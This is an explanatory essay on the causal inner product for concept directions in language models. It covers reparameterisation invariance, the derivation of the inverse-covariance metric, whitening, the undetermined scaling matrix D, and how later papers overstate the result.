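# The causal inner product for concept directions and the choices it depends on

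## Why does a concept direction need an inner product, and why does training not supply one?

The causal inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles among the vectors that a language model uses to choose its next word. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024) while trying to make precise the popular idea that a high-level concept, such as the tense of a verb or the language of a text, corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space. Researchers use such directions to predict and change a model's output. Comparing two directions requires measuring the angle between them, but a language model's training objective does not determine that angle.

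### How a language model scores tokens

A language model takes a text x and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. It does this with two kinds of vector. The network turns the whole text into one list of d numbers, the context embedding λ(x). It also stores a list of d numbers for each token y, the unembedding vector γ(y). Multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adding up gives the dot product λ(x)ᵀγ(y), which is the score of token y. The softmax formula then turns scores into probabilities:

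P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so it drops out when one divides the probability of token a by that of token b. Taking the logarithm leaves

log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(a) − γ(b)).

The ratio of the probabilities the model assigns to two tokens therefore depends on the tokens only through the difference between their unembedding vectors.

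### Concepts as directions

"King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair because they differ in sex and, ideally, in nothing else. The French words "roi" and "reine" form another pair for the same concept. If the model encodes this contrast consistently, the differences γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("reine") − γ("roi") point in the same direction, though their lengths may differ. That shared direction is the concept direction of male⇒female, and the arrow fixes its sign. The same four words also give the concept English⇒French, through the differences γ("roi") − γ("king") and γ("reine") − γ("queen"). Park and colleagues define a concept direction strictly, requiring every pair's difference to be a positive multiple of the same vector. Real models satisfy this only approximately, so researchers average the differences over a list of pairs.

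A concept direction γ̄ is useful even before anyone chooses a geometry. By the formula above, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal λ(x)ᵀγ̄ times a positive number that depends on the pair. The sign of this dot product with the context embedding λ(x) therefore shows which word the model makes more probable in each counterfactual pair of the concept.

Other questions compare concept directions, such as whether the direction for French is close to the direction for Spanish, or whether a change of sex also changes the language. Researchers answer the first kind of question with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They answer the second with projection, which splits a vector into a part along a given direction and a perpendicular remainder. Deleting the part along the direction is a common way to try to erase a concept.

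Both operations need an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors of the same space to get a number. A matrix M specifies the rule:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv.

In the inner product ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, the matrix M must be symmetric and positive definite, where positive definite means that uᵀMu is greater than zero for every nonzero vector u. The length of u is then √⟨u, u⟩, the cosine between u and v is ⟨u, v⟩ divided by the product of their lengths, and the part of v along u is (⟨u, v⟩ / ⟨u, u⟩) u. The identity matrix gives ordinary Euclidean geometry. Other choices of M can give different angles between the same vectors. For example, if M has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have inner product 1 and lengths 1 and √2, so their cosine is about 0.71 and they are 45 degrees apart.

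The model computes λ(x)ᵀγ(y), which multiplies a vector from the space of contexts by one from the space of tokens. This gives no rule for multiplying two token differences. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) describe a common practice that ignores the distinction between the two spaces, which is to add a probe vector, meant to act on context embeddings, to a context embedding. They call this a type mismatch, valid only when the geometry is Euclidean, and they see little reason to expect that it is.

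### The same model with different angles

Take any invertible d × d matrix A and any fixed vector β, and rewrite the model's vectors as follows:

new γ(y) = Aγ(y) + β,  new λ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. The new score of token y is λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)ᵀγ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β. The last term depends on the text but not on the token, so it raises all scores equally and the softmax cancels it. Every probability stays exactly as it was, for every text. This is a reparameterisation. Park and colleagues draw the consequence: the training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it cannot favour one version over another.

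A toy model with two dimensions and four tokens shows how this affects angles. If A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and β is zero, the reparameterisation changes a text's context embedding from (2, 1) to (2, −1).

| Token | γ before | γ after | Score, before and after | Probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.03 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.24 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.09 |
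| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.64 |

Before the change, male⇒female is (1, 0) and English⇒French is (0, 1), so they are perpendicular. Afterwards they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a Euclidean cosine of 0.71. The same model would therefore appear to represent sex and language separately in the first version and to entangle them in the second.

The disagreement also affects edits to the model, because the same edit can turn two exact copies of one model into different models. Suppose an engineer uses Euclidean projection to remove the component of the "roi" vector along male⇒female. In the first version, that component is zero, so the score of "roi" stays at 1. In the second version, the projection changes the vector from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which lowers the score to −1 and the probability of "roi" from 0.09 to about 0.01.

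A suitable choice of A can give any two nonparallel directions any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, not just 45. Because (Au)ᵀ(Av) = uᵀ(AᵀA)v, using the Euclidean inner product after the rewriting is the same as using the inner product given by M = AᵀA on the original vectors. Every symmetric positive definite M has this form, so choosing coordinates is equivalent to choosing an inner product.

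*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) described this problem for word vectors, which researchers compare by cosine similarity even though the training objective permits transformations that change the cosines. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in two small image classifiers by inserting an invertible matrix before the last layer and its inverse into the layer itself. The predictions all stayed the same, but cosines between hidden vectors changed by an average of 0.13 in a network trained on handwritten digits and 0.05 in one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In both networks, the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members of either list) of 0.72. Cain interprets this figure for the digits network as 28%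 of neighbours changing, but that is too high. For two lists of ten, an overlap of 0.72 means that they share about 8.4 members, so about 16% changed. The exact sizes of these effects matter little because they depend on how strongly the chosen matrix distorts the space.

### Could training settle the matter in some other way?

The argument so far concerns only the training objective, but training involves more than that. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) compared two ways of training a recommender system's embeddings and found that whether cosine similarity reflects similarity depends on regularisation, the penalty that keeps the numbers small. Arbitrarily rescaling the dimensions leaves one of the two penalties unchanged but changes the other. A penalty on the size of the unembedding vectors would likewise differ between versions of a language model that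 give identical probabilities. The optimiser may also favour some versions over others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) says that although an invertible linear change does not appear to alter how a network operates, training is not invariant to such changes. It treats the relative scale of directions as information worth keeping.

The penalty on large numbers is a fair objection to the claim that training is equally likely to produce every version, because it favours versions with small numbers. It is much weaker evidence that the angles in the resulting version mean anything. It would take a further argument to show that favouring small numbers makes those angles reflect the relation between sex and language.

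Architecture also appears to limit how a model can be rewritten without changing its function. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, note that virtually all widely used models normalise their last hidden vector before the unembedding step, which places it on a sphere. A general A⁻ᵀ would stretch that sphere into an ellipsoid. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods, cites a theorem that a transformer with the common RMS normalisation computes exactly the same function if every matrix that reads from or writes to its running hidden state is rotated by the same rotation. Rotations preserve angles, so if they were the only exact rewritings available to a real network, Euclidean angles would at least be well defined.

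Rescaling coordinates can also preserve the model's outputs. The normalisation step commonly ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor, and moving these factors into or out of the unembedding vectors changes no scores. Moving the old factors in, rotating, and taking new factors out gives a network with the same architecture and outputs. The matrix AᵀA for the whole operation can be any symmetric positive definite matrix, because every such matrix is the product of a rotation, a rescaling of coordinates and the reverse rotation. The choice of inner product is therefore unrestricted again, at least where the model stores its input and output word vectors separately.

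### What survives

Reparameterisation preserves the pairing of λ(x) with a difference of unembedding vectors, because that pairing determines the probabilities. Parallel differences also stay parallel, because if one difference is three times another, A times the first is still three times A times the second. In the toy model, "reine" minus "roi" equals "queen" minus "king" in both versions. So a concept direction exists in every version or in none, and it gives the same log-odds in each. Reparameterisation does not preserve angles or lengths, so perpendicularity, projections and lists of nearest neighbours can also change.

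Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that under a mild condition, the context embeddings of two models with identical outputs can differ only by a matrix. Let one model have vectors λ₁ and γ₁ and the other λ₂ and γ₂, all in d dimensions. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so (γ₁(a) − γ₁(b))ᵀλ₁(x) = (γ₂(a) − γ₂(b))ᵀλ₂(x) for every pair of tokens. Take d pairs whose differences are linearly independent in each model, and stack the differences as the columns of matrices L₁ and L₂. Then L₁ᵀλ₁(x) = L₂ᵀλ₂(x), and since both matrices are invertible, one fixed matrix converts λ₁(x) into λ₂(x) for every text. The condition, called diversity, is that the token differences and the context embeddings each span all d dimensions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*,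 consider it easily met in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removes the diversity condition and lets the two models have different numbers of dimensions. Some components of the vectors may then never affect a score, and those components can take any form. On the subspaces that do affect scores, two models have the same output probabilities if and only if an invertible linear map connects them. The paper uses this result to work out which linear regularities all models with the same output probabilities share. For example, suppose the question "Is the text written in English?" is appended to a text. In some models, a fixed linear map plus a constant takes the text's embedding to the part of the text-plus-question embedding that matters for the answer. If the relevant directions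 lie in the subspaces that affect scores, either all models with the same output probabilities have this property or none do.

The guarantee for parallelism is slightly weaker. Marconato and colleagues prove that, within the subspace that affects scores, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds in the two pairs are proportional across all texts. The model's behaviour therefore determines parallelism within that subspace. Two equivalent models may differ outside it, but under diversity the subspace is the whole space. The toy example rules out a similar theorem for angles.

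These guarantees apply only when two models' output distributions are exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose output distributions are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but whose embeddings no linear map comes close to matching. Two separately trained language models may well be such a pair. The reparameterisation argument still holds because it concerns only one model and its exact rewritings, which are enough to show that Euclidean angles have no guaranteed meaning.

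Choosing M therefore requires a principle that meets two conditions. M must change along with the vectors, so that all rewritings of a model yield the same angles. The angles must also be connected with meaning, because a rule could yield consistent angles that carry no information about sex or language. Park and colleagues proposed to start from meaning. Concepts that can vary independently, such as male⇒female and English⇒French, should have perpendicular directions, and they call an inner product causal if it makes such directions perpendicular.

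## What is the causal inner product, and how is it derived?

Park and colleagues model a concept as a hidden variable that depends on the text and influences the next word. Two concepts W and Z, each with the values 0 and 1, are causally separable if every combination of their values has a well-defined output word Y(w, z). Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable because their four combinations give "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no word is both the French and the Russian counterpart of an English word.

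Separability depends on which combinations exist, not on how common they are. Sex and language would remain separable even if most French texts were about men. Other pairs are harder to judge, and the definition includes no procedure for doing so.

An inner product with matrix M is causal if

γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z,

where γ̄_W and γ̄_Z are the concept directions. Park and colleagues impose this requirement and do not derive it from training. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch presents it as something "we're going to input" and adds that the Euclidean inner product generally lacks the property. The main argument for imposing it is that it connects two uses of concept directions that otherwise have no obvious relation.

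### From reading a concept to changing it

Researchers can read a concept from a context embedding by taking its dot product with the concept direction γ̄_W, which gives the concept's log-odds up to a positive factor. To change the concept, they add a vector to the context embedding, which is called steering, but the right vector is generally not γ̄_W. In the rewritten version of the toy model with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", male⇒female is (1, 0), English⇒French is (1, 1) and the context embedding is (2, −1). Adding (1, 0) to the context embedding raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" from 2 to 3, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" from 1 to 2, so the output becomes more French as well as more feminine. Adding (1, −1) instead also raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" to 3, but leaves those of "roi" against "king" at 1.

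Park and colleagues define the steering direction λ̄_W through pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second text must make W = 1 more probable, and for each separable concept Z it must leave the probability of Z given W unchanged. The steering direction is the common direction of the differences between the context embeddings of such texts. Because log-odds are dot products, the requirements on the texts translate into requirements on the direction:

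λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0.

Adding cλ̄_W to a context embedding therefore changes the log-odds of W in proportion to c and does not affect those of Z.

The unification theorem (Theorem 3.2) states that under a causal inner product, Mγ̄_W equals λ̄_W up to a positive factor, so multiplying by M turns the direction that reads a concept into the direction that changes it. The proof shows that Mγ̄_W meets both requirements for λ̄_W. Its dot product with γ̄_W is positive because M is positive definite, and its dot product with γ̄_Z is zero because the inner product is causal. To show that no other direction qualifies, Park and colleagues assume that W has d − 1 separable partners whose directions, together with γ̄_W, form a basis of the space. The vectors that have zero dot product with all d − 1 partner directions form a single line, and requiring a positive dot product with γ̄_W selects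 one half of that line.

This is useful because word pairs are easy to list, but it is hard to find two texts that differ in their effect on only one concept. An engineer who knows M can compute a steering direction from word pairs alone.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why turning the vectors that read concepts into steering vectors requires extra structure, such as an inner product. If a rewriting multiplies the context embeddings by an invertible matrix, it multiplies steering vectors by the same matrix, but it multiplies reading vectors by the inverse of its transpose. They prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning reading vectors into steering vectors that is compatible with every such rewriting is the one that turns them all into zero. With an inner product, the conversion gives the corresponding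 steering vector in every version of the model, provided that M changes along with the model's vectors.

The theorem's guarantee applies to log-odds within counterfactual pairs, and Park and colleagues caution in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that these are not probabilities. Suppose "king", "queen" and "friend" are the only tokens and all have a score of 0, so each has a probability of one third. Steering towards female raises the score of "queen" by 2 and leaves the other two unchanged. The log-odds of "friend" against "king" stay at 0, but the probability of "friend" falls from 0.33 to 0.11.

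### Using the vocabulary to find M

The unification theorem assumes that a causal inner product exists but gives no way to compute one. In principle, one could collect many concept directions and solve for a matrix M that makes every separable pair perpendicular. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible because it would take too many concepts and each direction is hard to estimate. The version of Meta's LLaMA-2 they studied has 4,096 dimensions, so a symmetric M has about 8.4 million independent entries. Each separable pair supplies one equation, and the 27 concepts in their experiments form only 351 pairs, not all of them separable.

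The derivation uses the vocabulary instead. If you learn that a randomly drawn word is French, you still know little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. To make this precise, the derivation measures concept W in token y by the dot product λ̄_Wᵀγ(y), which is also the amount by which adding λ̄_W to the context embedding raises the token's score.

Let γ be the unembedding vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Assumption 3.3 is that if W and Z are causally separable, the readings λ̄_Wᵀγ and λ̄_Zᵀγ are independent. The derivation needs only the weaker condition that they are uncorrelated. Park and colleagues specify the vocabulary because separable concepts may be correlated in running text, for example if the French texts are mostly about men. The uniform draw gives common and rare tokens the same weight.

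Two quantities are uncorrelated when their covariance is zero, and the covariance is the average product of their deviations from their means. The covariance matrix collects these averages for all pairs of coordinates:

Cov(γ) = average over tokens of (γ(y) − μ)(γ(y) − μ)ᵀ,

where μ is the mean unembedding vector. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives the recipe for computing it. One stacks the token vectors as the rows of a matrix, subtracts μ from every row to get a matrix C, and computes CᵀC/n, where n is the number of tokens.

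For any fixed vectors u and v, the covariance of uᵀγ and vᵀγ is uᵀCov(γ)v, which is the variance of uᵀγ when u = v. The uncorrelatedness assumption therefore becomes λ̄_WᵀCov(γ)λ̄_Z = 0. This equation relates the unknown steering directions to Cov(γ), which we can compute from the model's weights.

### The proof of the explicit form

Theorem 3.4 assumes a causal inner product with an unknown matrix M and a concept frame W₁, …, W_d, a set of mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. G is the matrix whose columns are these directions γ̄ᵢ, each rescaled so that γ̄ᵢᵀMγ̄ᵢ = 1.

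The entry of GᵀMG in row i and column j is γ̄ᵢᵀMγ̄ⱼ. It is 1 if i = j, because of the rescaling, and 0 otherwise, because the inner product is causal. Therefore

GᵀMG = I.

G is invertible because its columns form a basis. Solving for M gives M = G⁻ᵀG⁻¹, and inverting both sides gives the first half of the theorem:

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

The vocabulary enters in the second half. The frame supplies each of its concepts with the d − 1 partners that the unification theorem requires, so Mγ̄ᵢ is a steering direction for Wᵢ. The reading of Wᵢ in a token is then γ̄ᵢᵀMγ. For two different concepts in the frame, the uncorrelatedness assumption gives

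0 = Cov(γ̄ᵢᵀMγ, γ̄ⱼᵀMγ) = γ̄ᵢᵀM Cov(γ) Mγ̄ⱼ.

The expression on the right is the entry in row i and column j of GᵀM Cov(γ) MG. All entries off the diagonal are thus zero. The diagonal entries are the variances of the readings, which are positive as long as the token vectors spread out in every direction. Park and colleagues call this diagonal matrix D⁻¹:

GᵀM Cov(γ) MG = D⁻¹.

Since GᵀMG = I, GᵀM is G⁻¹ and MG is G⁻ᵀ. Substituting these gives G⁻¹Cov(γ)G⁻ᵀ = D⁻¹, and multiplying by G on the left and Gᵀ on the right gives

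Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

Inverting both sides, then multiplying by Gᵀ on the left and G on the right, produces the second half of the theorem:

GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D.

Because GᵀM = G⁻¹, the readings of the frame concepts in a token are the token's coordinates in the frame. The assumption therefore means that each token vector is a weighted sum of concept directions, with coefficients that are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Such vectors have covariance GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

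The last step is a choice. The theorem leaves the d positive numbers in D undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1. Then Cov(γ) = GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹, so

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

If D = I, every frame concept's reading has variance 1 when the concept's direction has length 1. Two concepts also have uncorrelated readings exactly when their directions are perpendicular under this metric. This is because, with Mγ̄_W and Mγ̄_Z as the steering directions, the covariance of the readings is γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹Cov(γ)Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z, which simplifies to the inner product γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z.

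### Whitening

The unembedding vectors form a cloud that is long in some directions and thin in others. Whitening is the linear change of coordinates that makes the spread equal:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ).

The new vectors have the identity matrix as their covariance, so their variance is 1 in every direction. The ordinary dot product of two whitened differences equals γ̄ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄′ in the original coordinates. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives this as an equivalent definition of the causal inner product. Under this metric, a difference between two tokens is long if it is large relative to the vocabulary's spread in that direction. Other whitening matrices differ from this one only by rotations or reflections, which preserve lengths and angles.

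We must multiply the context embeddings by Cov(γ)^(1/2) to keep the model's probabilities unchanged. In the new coordinates, M is the identity matrix, so we can use the same vector to measure a concept and to change it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this construction and treats the result as one semantic space shared by texts and tokens.

The metric also gives each steering vector v a length, which in the original coordinates is √(vᵀCov(γ)v). This is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the changes in score that v produces. A steering vector is long if it raises some tokens' scores much more than others'. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect the length, just as it doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. *Toward a Flexible Framework* normalises differences between context embeddings in two ways, using either this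 length or Euclidean length.

Whitening can also mean transforming a network's hidden states using their covariance over a set of inputs. Cain describes this as a choice of coordinates that fixes the metric. The causal inner product instead uses the covariance of the token vectors and requires no sample of texts. At the final layer, the two procedures generally give different angles.

### Invariance under reparameterisation

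The inverse covariance meets the first condition on a principled choice of M, which is that all rewritings of a model must yield the same angles. Suppose a reparameterisation changes γ(y) into Aγ(y) + β. The constant β moves the mean by the same amount and drops out of every deviation, so the new covariance is A Cov(γ) Aᵀ. The concept directions become Aγ̄ and Aγ̄′. Their new inner product is

(Aγ̄)ᵀ(A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹(Aγ̄′) = γ̄ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹A⁻¹Aγ̄′ = γ̄ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄′.

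Every A cancels, which generally does not happen in the Euclidean dot product. The toy model shows the difference in numbers:

| Quantity | Original version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Male⇒female | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| English⇒French | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cov(γ), by rows | (0.25, 0), (0, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.25), (0.25, 0.25) |
| Cov(γ)⁻¹, by rows | (4, 0), (0, 4) | (4, −4), (−4, 8) |
| Euclidean dot product of the two directions | 0 | 1 |
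| Causal inner product of the two directions | 0 | 0 |
| Causal length of each direction | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying the matrix in the last column by (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which points the same way as the steering direction found earlier, (1, −1).

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tests the symmetry behind this calculation numerically. It applied 100 random reparameterisations to a softmax with 32 dimensions and 10 classes. Across 1,000 hidden states, no probability changed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

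Invariance alone is weak support for the causal inner product, because the cancellation doesn't depend on any facts about concepts and would also work if the token vectors were random. The claim that the resulting angles are related to meaning requires the premises of Theorem 3.4.

### The premises

The derivation of M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ takes for granted that concepts have directions at all, and it needs five further premises.

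1. A causal inner product exists. This can fail, because nonzero vectors that are mutually perpendicular are linearly independent. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually separable concepts, and if a language has more of them, each with its own direction, no inner product can make them all perpendicular.

2. A full concept frame exists. LLaMA-2 would need 4,096 mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. Combined with the first premise, this means that no further concept can be separable from every member of the frame, since its direction would have to be perpendicular to the whole space.

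3. Each token has the same weight in the covariance. The algebra would go through with other weights, but they would produce a different matrix and would require the readings to be uncorrelated under those weights.

4. The readings of separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Separability requires only that a word exist for each combination of values. A vocabulary could contain all four combinations and still have far more masculine French words than feminine ones, so this premise is an additional claim about the token list.

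5. D is the identity matrix. Theorem 3.4 implies that Cov(γ)⁻¹ makes the frame directions perpendicular whatever the true D is, because GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G is diagonal in every case. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer D = I, and other values change the lengths of the frame directions relative to one another and the angles between directions outside the frame.

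## How many inner products fit the definition?

Setting D to the identity matrix selects one inner product from a large family. Park and colleagues measure the size of this family by counting unknowns and equations. A symmetric d × d matrix M has d(d − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal and d entries on it, so it has d(d − 1)/2 + d unknowns. A concept frame contains d(d − 1)/2 pairs of concepts, and each pair gives one equation because its two directions must be perpendicular. This leaves d free numbers. LLaMA-2 has 4,096 dimensions, which gives 8,386,560 equations and 8,390,656 unknowns. One of the 4,096 free numbers only sets the overall scale of M, so the other 4,095 are the ones that affect angles.

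Park and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not determine these numbers: "We do not have a principle for picking out a unique choice of D."

The assumption about the vocabulary doesn't supply the missing equations. It requires the readings of the frame concepts to be uncorrelated across tokens, and changing D only rescales each reading, which leaves them uncorrelated. Invariance under reparameterisation doesn't determine D either. If the concept directions change along with the token vectors, each choice of D gives angles that stay the same in all rewritings of a model.

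### Two metrics for the same concepts

As an example that is not from the paper, suppose a model has two dimensions and the covariance matrix of its token vectors has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). Let the male⇒female direction be "queen" minus "king", equal to (2, 1), and let the English⇒French direction be "roi" minus "king", equal to (2, −1). If the model is perfectly consistent, "reine" minus "king" is the sum of these directions, (4, 0), and "queen" minus "roi" is their difference, (0, 2).

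Both matrices in the following table satisfy every condition of Theorem 3.4, the explicit-form theorem. M₁ is the inverse covariance and M₂ is an alternative.

| Quantity | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse of M, by rows | (4, 0), (0, 1) | (6, 1), (1, 1.5) |
| M, by rows | (0.25, 0), (0, 1) | (0.1875, −0.125), (−0.125, 0.75) |
| Diagonal of D | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Cosine between male⇒female and English⇒French | 0 | 0 |
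| Length of "queen" minus "king" | 1.41 | 1 |
| Length of "roi" minus "king" | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Cosine between "reine" minus "king" and "queen" minus "roi" | 0 | −1/3 |

The last row compares the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are perpendicular under M₁ and about 109 degrees apart under M₂.

The four words form a parallelogram with "king" and "reine" at opposite corners. Requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular makes the parallelogram a rectangle, but D still sets the ratio of its sides. The diagonals are perpendicular only if the rectangle is a square. If the sides have lengths a and b, the cosine of the angle between the diagonals is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²), which can take any value strictly between −1 and 1. The definition therefore permits every angle between the diagonals except 0 and 180 degrees, the same range that would be possible with no restriction on the inner product.

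The steering direction of a frame concept is the same under every D, in any number of dimensions, because the other d − 1 frame directions determine it. For example, the steering vectors for male⇒female are (0.5, 1) under M₁ and (0.25, 0.5) under M₂, which differ only in length. Removing a frame concept from a vector by projection also gives the same result under every D, because the vector is a weighted sum of frame directions and the projection deletes that concept's term.

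The differences appear with directions that combine several frame concepts. Suppose an engineer multiplies (4, 0) by M to steer from "king" towards "reine". Under M₁ the result is (1, 0), which raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "roi" against "king" by 2 each. Under M₂ it is (0.75, −0.5), which raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1 and of "roi" against "king" by 2. Here D determines how the steering is divided between sex and language.

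D also affects how similar two inseparable concepts appear. English⇒French and French⇒Spanish cannot both belong to one frame, so at least one is a combination of frame directions, and the size of their cosine generally depends on D. Park and colleagues report a high cosine for this pair under D = I. Another D could make it higher or lower and still satisfy every condition of the theorem.

### Every inner product qualifies for some set of concepts

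Park and colleagues add that although they have no unique inner product, they can rule out most candidates. For example, the Euclidean inner product is not causal if no D lets M = I satisfy the theorem's equations. Whether such a D exists depends on which concepts make up the frame.

The Euclidean inner product fails in the example above because the dot product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 3, so the directions are not perpendicular. If the separable concepts instead lay along (1, 0) and (0, 1), they would be perpendicular in the Euclidean sense. The readings would be the two coordinates of the token vectors, which are uncorrelated because the covariance matrix is diagonal. The Euclidean inner product would then satisfy the theorem, with 0.25 and 1 on the diagonal of D.

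The same holds in any number of dimensions. The principal axes of the token cloud are the perpendicular directions along which its coordinates are uncorrelated. If the frame concepts lie along those axes, the Euclidean inner product is causal for the frame.

A standard result of linear algebra, the simultaneous diagonalisation of two matrices, extends this to every inner product. Take any symmetric positive definite M. The matrix

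M^(−1/2) Cov(γ)⁻¹ M^(−1/2)

is also symmetric and positive definite, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1. Put them in the columns of a matrix Q and call the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues D. Now define G = M^(−1/2)Q. Then

GᵀMG = QᵀQ = I and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D.

The columns of G satisfy the theorem's two equations: they are perpendicular under M, and their readings are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For any M, there are d directions that would make M a causal inner product for the frame if they were the directions of mutually separable concepts.

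So the theorem excludes no inner product until the separable concepts are specified. Once a full frame is known, it excludes nearly all of them, leaving a family with 4,096 free parameters in a space of about 8.4 million dimensions. But nobody has a full frame for a real model, and the covariance matrix does not determine which concepts are separable.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related complaint that a rule giving zero for every two different vectors would count as a causal inner product. This is wrong as stated, because no inner product behaves this way. For any nonzero vector v, the vectors v and 2v are different, but their inner product is twice the squared length of v, which is positive. The post is still right that the definition is permissive, as can be shown by simultaneous diagonalisation.

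### How the family became a single metric

Even if all its premises hold, Park and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the inverse covariance makes the directions within a frame perpendicular. It gives no such guarantee for separable concepts that do not belong together to any complete frame, unless D is a multiple of the identity. Under the true causal inner product, whichever it is, separable concepts are perpendicular by definition. Later papers often describe the result as if it had identified one geometry. For example, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, write that Park and colleagues demonstrated "the appropriate geometric structure" for concept directions, namely the one defined by the inverse covariance, and that separable concepts are "provably orthogonal" under it.

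*Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) states that the inverse covariance "defines the LRH inner product", where LRH stands for linear representation hypothesis, and that it makes unrelated concepts perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* also defines the causal inner product by the covariance formula. Defining it this way is legitimate, but it changes the status of the main claim. If the causal inner product is defined as any inner product that makes separable concepts perpendicular, their perpendicularity is guaranteed but the matrix is unknown. Defining it by the formula fixes the matrix, but researchers then have to measure whether separable concepts are perpendicular. A paper that uses the formula and also claims the guarantee needs the premises of Theorem 3.4 to connect the two.

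Other descriptions are more careful. *Toward a Flexible Framework* uses the phrase "a causal inner product" and presents the covariance formula as a concrete example. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) say that "an appropriate choice of inner product" can unify the different notions of linear representation, which allows for more than one such inner product.

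*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* is partly responsible for the stronger reading. Its abstract says that the paper will "identify a particular (non-Euclidean) inner product", and its discussion of related work says that a suitable assumption can pick out an inner product that respects semantic closeness. Only after the theorem, in the middle of the paper, does it say that it lacks a principle for choosing D. The follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, omits this statement. It says that some invertible matrix A turns the causal inner product into the Euclidean one, and that "we can estimate A as the whitening operation". A footnote says that this glosses over technical details and refers to the first paper. The word "estimate" suggests that there is a true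 matrix and that whitening approximates it. But for any D other than a multiple of the identity, whitening would give the wrong angles even with perfect data.

### The case for setting D to the identity

Setting D = I removes G, the matrix of frame directions, from the formula for M, so M is the inverse covariance whatever the frame concepts are. Setting D to another positive multiple of I only rescales M. If the diagonal entries of D are not all equal, computing M requires knowing G, which in LLaMA-2 means knowing 4,096 concept directions.

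A stronger argument for the inverse covariance uses invariance. Suppose a rule computes M from the covariance matrix alone and gives the same angles in every rewriting of a model. We can rewrite the model so that its covariance is the identity. Rotating the coordinates then leaves the covariance unchanged, so the rule must return the same M. But M must also rotate with the vectors to preserve the angles. Only multiples of the identity are unchanged by every rotation, so M must be one of them, and undoing the rewriting turns it into a multiple of Cov(γ)⁻¹. Any other rule that preserves the angles must use additional information, such as which concepts are involved.

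This makes the inverse covariance the natural choice for someone who has no concept list. The argument depends on the rule being given very little information. Like invariance itself, it is not evidence that the resulting angles reflect meaning.

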